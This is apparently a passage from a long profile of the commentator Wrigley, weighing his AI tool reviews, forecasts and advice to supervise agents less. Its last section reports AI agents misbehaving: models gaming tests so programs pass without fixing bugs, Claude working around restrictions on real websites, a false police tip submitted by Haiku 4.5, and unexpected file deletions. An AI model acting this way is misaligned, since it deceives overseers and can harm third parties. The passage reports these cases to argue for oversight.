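The paper is a limited test of his claims. The firm had told its developers to produce more, and they could raise their count of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones. It's also hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order. A steady share of reverted changes among twice as many pull requests means about twice as many reverted changes, and some bad code stays in place because nobody notices it. Most importantly, the paper studied employed developers. A beginner working alone may have no colleague to review the code, so the steady revert rate is weak evidence about how Takeoff's newest students would do.

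Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether extra code becomes software that people use. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

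This bears directly on the invoicing app. An app earns money when customers find it and prefer it to the others. If AI helps many people publish apps but downloads don't keep up, the average new app will have fewer users, though the friend may still have done well. The findings are less relevant to the seven subscriptions. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff may never release it or record a download, so the benefit wouldn't appear in either measure. To test the claim about subscriptions, someone would have to follow small firms for a year or so after they cancelled and count how many had gone back to paying.

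## Model reviews and forecasts on X and YouTube

Wrigley also reviews new AI tools on X and YouTube. On release day or soon after, he records himself using the tool, posts a verdict and adds a prompt or workflow for viewers to copy. Speed matters because a new model may have a rival within days. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 less than a week after OpenAI and Google each released a competitor, as Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025).

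People can keep using a workflow they learned from Wrigley after they have forgotten his verdict on a model. In July 2025, the newsletter writer Alastair (2025) summarized Wrigley's tutorial on combining Claude Code with Obsidian, a program that keeps a user's notes as plain text files. The tutorial had ten workflows for turning the notes into a research assistant. Alastair credited it with starting him on Claude Code and on a "200-hour productivity journey", though it's unclear whether the figure refers to time saved or time spent.

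No good source gives dated counts of Wrigley's followers on X or subscribers on YouTube, so the size of this audience is uncertain.

Wrigley has said he has never done paid promotions. But he sells courses on Cursor and Claude Code, so his praise for either tool can bring him customers.

### From Devin to GPT-5

In March 2024, Wrigley posted a 27-minute demonstration of Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition. Few outsiders had access to Devin then, and programmers could learn more from an independent developer's long recording than from a short advertisement. But as with his later o1 pro request, one session couldn't show how often the agent failed.

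Wrigley reviewed OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and by December he had built the XML workflow around o1 pro.

The same month, he described OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, as the "early days of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to predict what comes next. His description is too vague to prove or disprove. Most outsiders could also judge o3 only by OpenAI's own test results, because the company had announced the model but not released it.

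In March 2025 he reviewed Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that browses the web and carries out general office tasks, and made a forecast about swarms of agents. He was more reserved about GPT-5 that August, finding it excellent for chat but worse for programming than Claude Code, an older product. The comparison was uneven because GPT-5 is a model, while Claude Code is a model plus the software that runs it.

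No good source preserves his reviews from 2026. Opus 4.5 is therefore the latest model on which his opinion is known in any detail.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and its harness

In *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, published in December 2025 after about two weeks of using the model, Wrigley called it the best for both code and agents. He argued that every few generations a model makes a new way of working possible. He thought GPT-4 had done this for chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, and Opus 4.5 for agents, which could now work reliably on longer tasks. He compared the model to Waymo, the driverless taxi service, whose passengers name a destination and leave the driving to the car.

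He gave much of the credit to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Anthropic offers its own harness to developers as the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same base as Claude Code. According to a talk summary from the AI Engineer conference (2026), developers can add connections to other services, sub-agents that handle part of a job, a project instructions file, reusable skills and commands, and permissions.

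Wrigley wrote that an agent's harness matters almost as much as its model, and that a developer with a bad harness "may as well have a bad model". He said a company serious about models should make its own harness, as Anthropic does, adapting the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that people who are serious about software should make their own hardware. He called the combination of model and harness the next major "unhobbling", meaning that it removed an obstacle that had kept a model from using abilities it already had. He guessed that builders could get about ten times more economic value out of it.

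Two features of Claude Code illustrate the idea. In plan mode, the agent works out an approach before editing anything, which Wrigley found improved results on complex tasks. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can handle at once (200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5), the harness compacts it into a summary. Wrigley wrote that performance used to fall sharply after compacting but now fell only slightly, partly because the model was better at inferring what the summary had left out.

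He also suggested that users describe a task aloud for five minutes and let the model organize what they said. For an important feature, they could ask for several versions and choose the best, which nobody would pay five human developers to do. They could also write pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, directly in the project and have the model turn it into working code.

Some of his judgments were more cautious. He thought the model was a good designer but not a world-class one, and he called its use of a computer's mouse and screen "somewhat of a toy" that was not ready for production. An Anthropic developer who described a harness for building web apps was more critical, finding many of Claude's designs "bland at best". The developer used the Claude Agent SDK to connect a generator agent to an evaluator, which scored each design and penalized generic work. Changing the software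 around Claude in this way produced bolder designs, which supports Wrigley's point about harnesses.

A test gave less support to his claim that Anthropic's harness was the best in the world. In February, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own default harnesses. In one of these, ReAct, the agent only takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Neither company's product seemed to outperform METR's defaults with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

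METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take skilled humans that long. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) examines this estimate. Harnesses still matter, since a model without tools or a loop can't edit a file. But a simple harness may be enough for tasks that an agent does alone, and plan mode may be most useful when a person is there to correct the plan.

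Wrigley's verdict on the model has more support. Willison wrote on January 4, 2026, that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point where a small improvement had made many harder coding problems solvable. Fowler, in *November Inflection* (2026), called Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness a key moment and recalled last writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. Fowler quotes Willison, so the two opinions aren't fully independent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, reported using Opus 4.5 and Claude Code for "essentially everything interesting" until the next version arrived two months later.

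Other programmers had much worse results, even with detailed specifications and step-by-step plans, and still had to find the model's bugs by hand. Differences in project size and type probably explain some of the disagreement.

### How the forecasts fared

Wrigley wrote in the same review that AI progress clearly wasn't slowing down. He was right, at least about programming. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Compared with the 4 hours and 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, that is

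27 / 4.83 ≈ 5.6 times

in about a year. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new, harder tasks.

Progress may have been uneven across fields. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little early data to be sure. Wrigley mostly reviews programming tools, so he was watching one of the areas where models improved fastest.

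In March 2025, Wrigley expected that within two to three years agents would never stop working and would run in swarms of thousands.

The swarms of agents came early. In January 2026, Willison published a conversation with Wilson Lin of the code editor company Cursor about a web browser that thousands of agents had built in parallel. By September, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

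Whether the forecast that agents "never stop working" comes true depends on how literally one reads it. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for less than four days. According to Silverman in *Silv's AI & dev updates* (2026), Anthropic's agent teams spent about two weeks on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer, while the staff mostly left them alone. METR's 27 hours measure how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent runs, so they can't be used to judge this forecast. An agent can already continue for as long as it has useful tasks and somebody pays for the tokens, so the forecast is close to true with more than a year left.

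Smaller swarms of agents also became available to ordinary programmers. In his Opus 4.5 review, Wrigley suggested giving a team of agents a shared file called chatroom.md for messages to each other. Two months later, Anthropic added experimental agent teams to Claude Code, with shared task lists and a mailbox system, as Silverman reported.

Wrigley also wrote that it "wouldn't surprise" him if Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation by early 2027. In February 2026, a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* (Mawson, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $965 billion three months later, more than the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised money earlier that year. In July, private sales of existing shares again put Anthropic ahead, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026).

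Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after selling shares to the public at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | $965 billion | $852 billion | Latest funding rounds |
| July | $1.2 trillion | $908 billion | Private sales of existing shares |
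| November 19 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | Anthropic's offer price; OpenAI's private target |
| November 26 | $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | Anthropic's public value; OpenAI's private value |

The last row comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison that put OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic's shares had been trading at about $82 that week, almost the offer price, so the gap between $1.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion probably comes from different ways of counting its shares. By December 1 the price was above $110. If Parekh's figure assumed a price of $82, Anthropic was then worth at least

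$1.2 trillion × 110 / 82 ≈ $1.6 trillion,

which is well above OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. Wrigley was therefore right more than six months early, although "it wouldn't surprise me" is weaker than a prediction, and he gave no probability.

One of his reasons also held up. He thought Anthropic's focus on business customers was "too obviously correct". Pejic (2026) reported in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Anthropic received 55 percent of business spending on language model APIs, close to double OpenAI's share. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI.

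Wrigley had also expected Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2026 to be "much higher than everyone expects", but doubted that it would grow tenfold again from about $10 billion. By late November it was running at $81 billion a year, according to Parekh, about eight times as much. He was right to doubt tenfold growth, but the rest of his forecast is hard to score because he gave no figure.

### Trusting agents more and watching them less

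Wrigley advised readers to treat Opus 4.5 as a coworker and to trust it more than they thought they should. He told them to give it harder tasks, let it work for longer and supervise it less. He said this would train them for the future of work and benefit them in both the short and the long term. He added that users who never had to reduce their trust in the model weren't trusting it enough.

There is a sensible argument behind the test. Someone who checks every line will rarely see the agent fail, but may waste hours on work it would have done correctly. Suppose watching a task takes 10 minutes and prevents a mistake that would otherwise happen 5 percent of the time. If the mistake takes an hour to fix, watching saves an average of

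0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes,

so it isn't worth the trouble. If the mistake deletes customer records and takes 40 hours to repair, watching saves an average of

0.05 × 2,400 = 120 minutes,

and is well worth it. Wrigley's advice suits a weekend project much better than a company's live database.

By METR's measure, Opus 4.5 failed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 4 hours and 50 minutes. A user who follows the advice and assigns longer jobs should expect more failures and has to check the results, even if they don't watch the work.

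The test also assumes that users notice when something goes wrong, which is harder if an agent cheats, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. When Wrigley gave his advice, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already described many cases of cheating by GPT-5, the model he had reviewed that August. METR found them partly through automated review of the model's reasoning, which most users don't have.

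More evidence followed in 2026, mostly on later models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December, with results from 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Even a low rate adds up. If everyday tasks resembled the scenarios, the chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks would be

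1 − 0.959²⁰ ≈ 57 percent

for Fable 5.2 and about 15 percent for Astra. Everyday tasks may offer fewer temptations than a safety test, so the real figures could be much lower. The range between models is more telling, because it means that trust one model has earned doesn't carry over to another.

Agents also exceeded their instructions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

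In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation as Opus 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Nobody detected and reported this for two months, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). None of this measures how often Opus 4.5 itself misbehaved.

Users can reduce the risk without watching every step. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, and found that the deletions were most common when users gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation in July 2026. Wrigley recommended E2B, a service for running agents in sandboxes, as a way to keep them working in the cloud overnight, but didn't discuss it as a precaution.

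Wrigley has said little publicly about AI safety. He discussed the dangers of AI products on the ARK Invest podcast in 2020, but no good source records his views on catastrophic risk or regulation.
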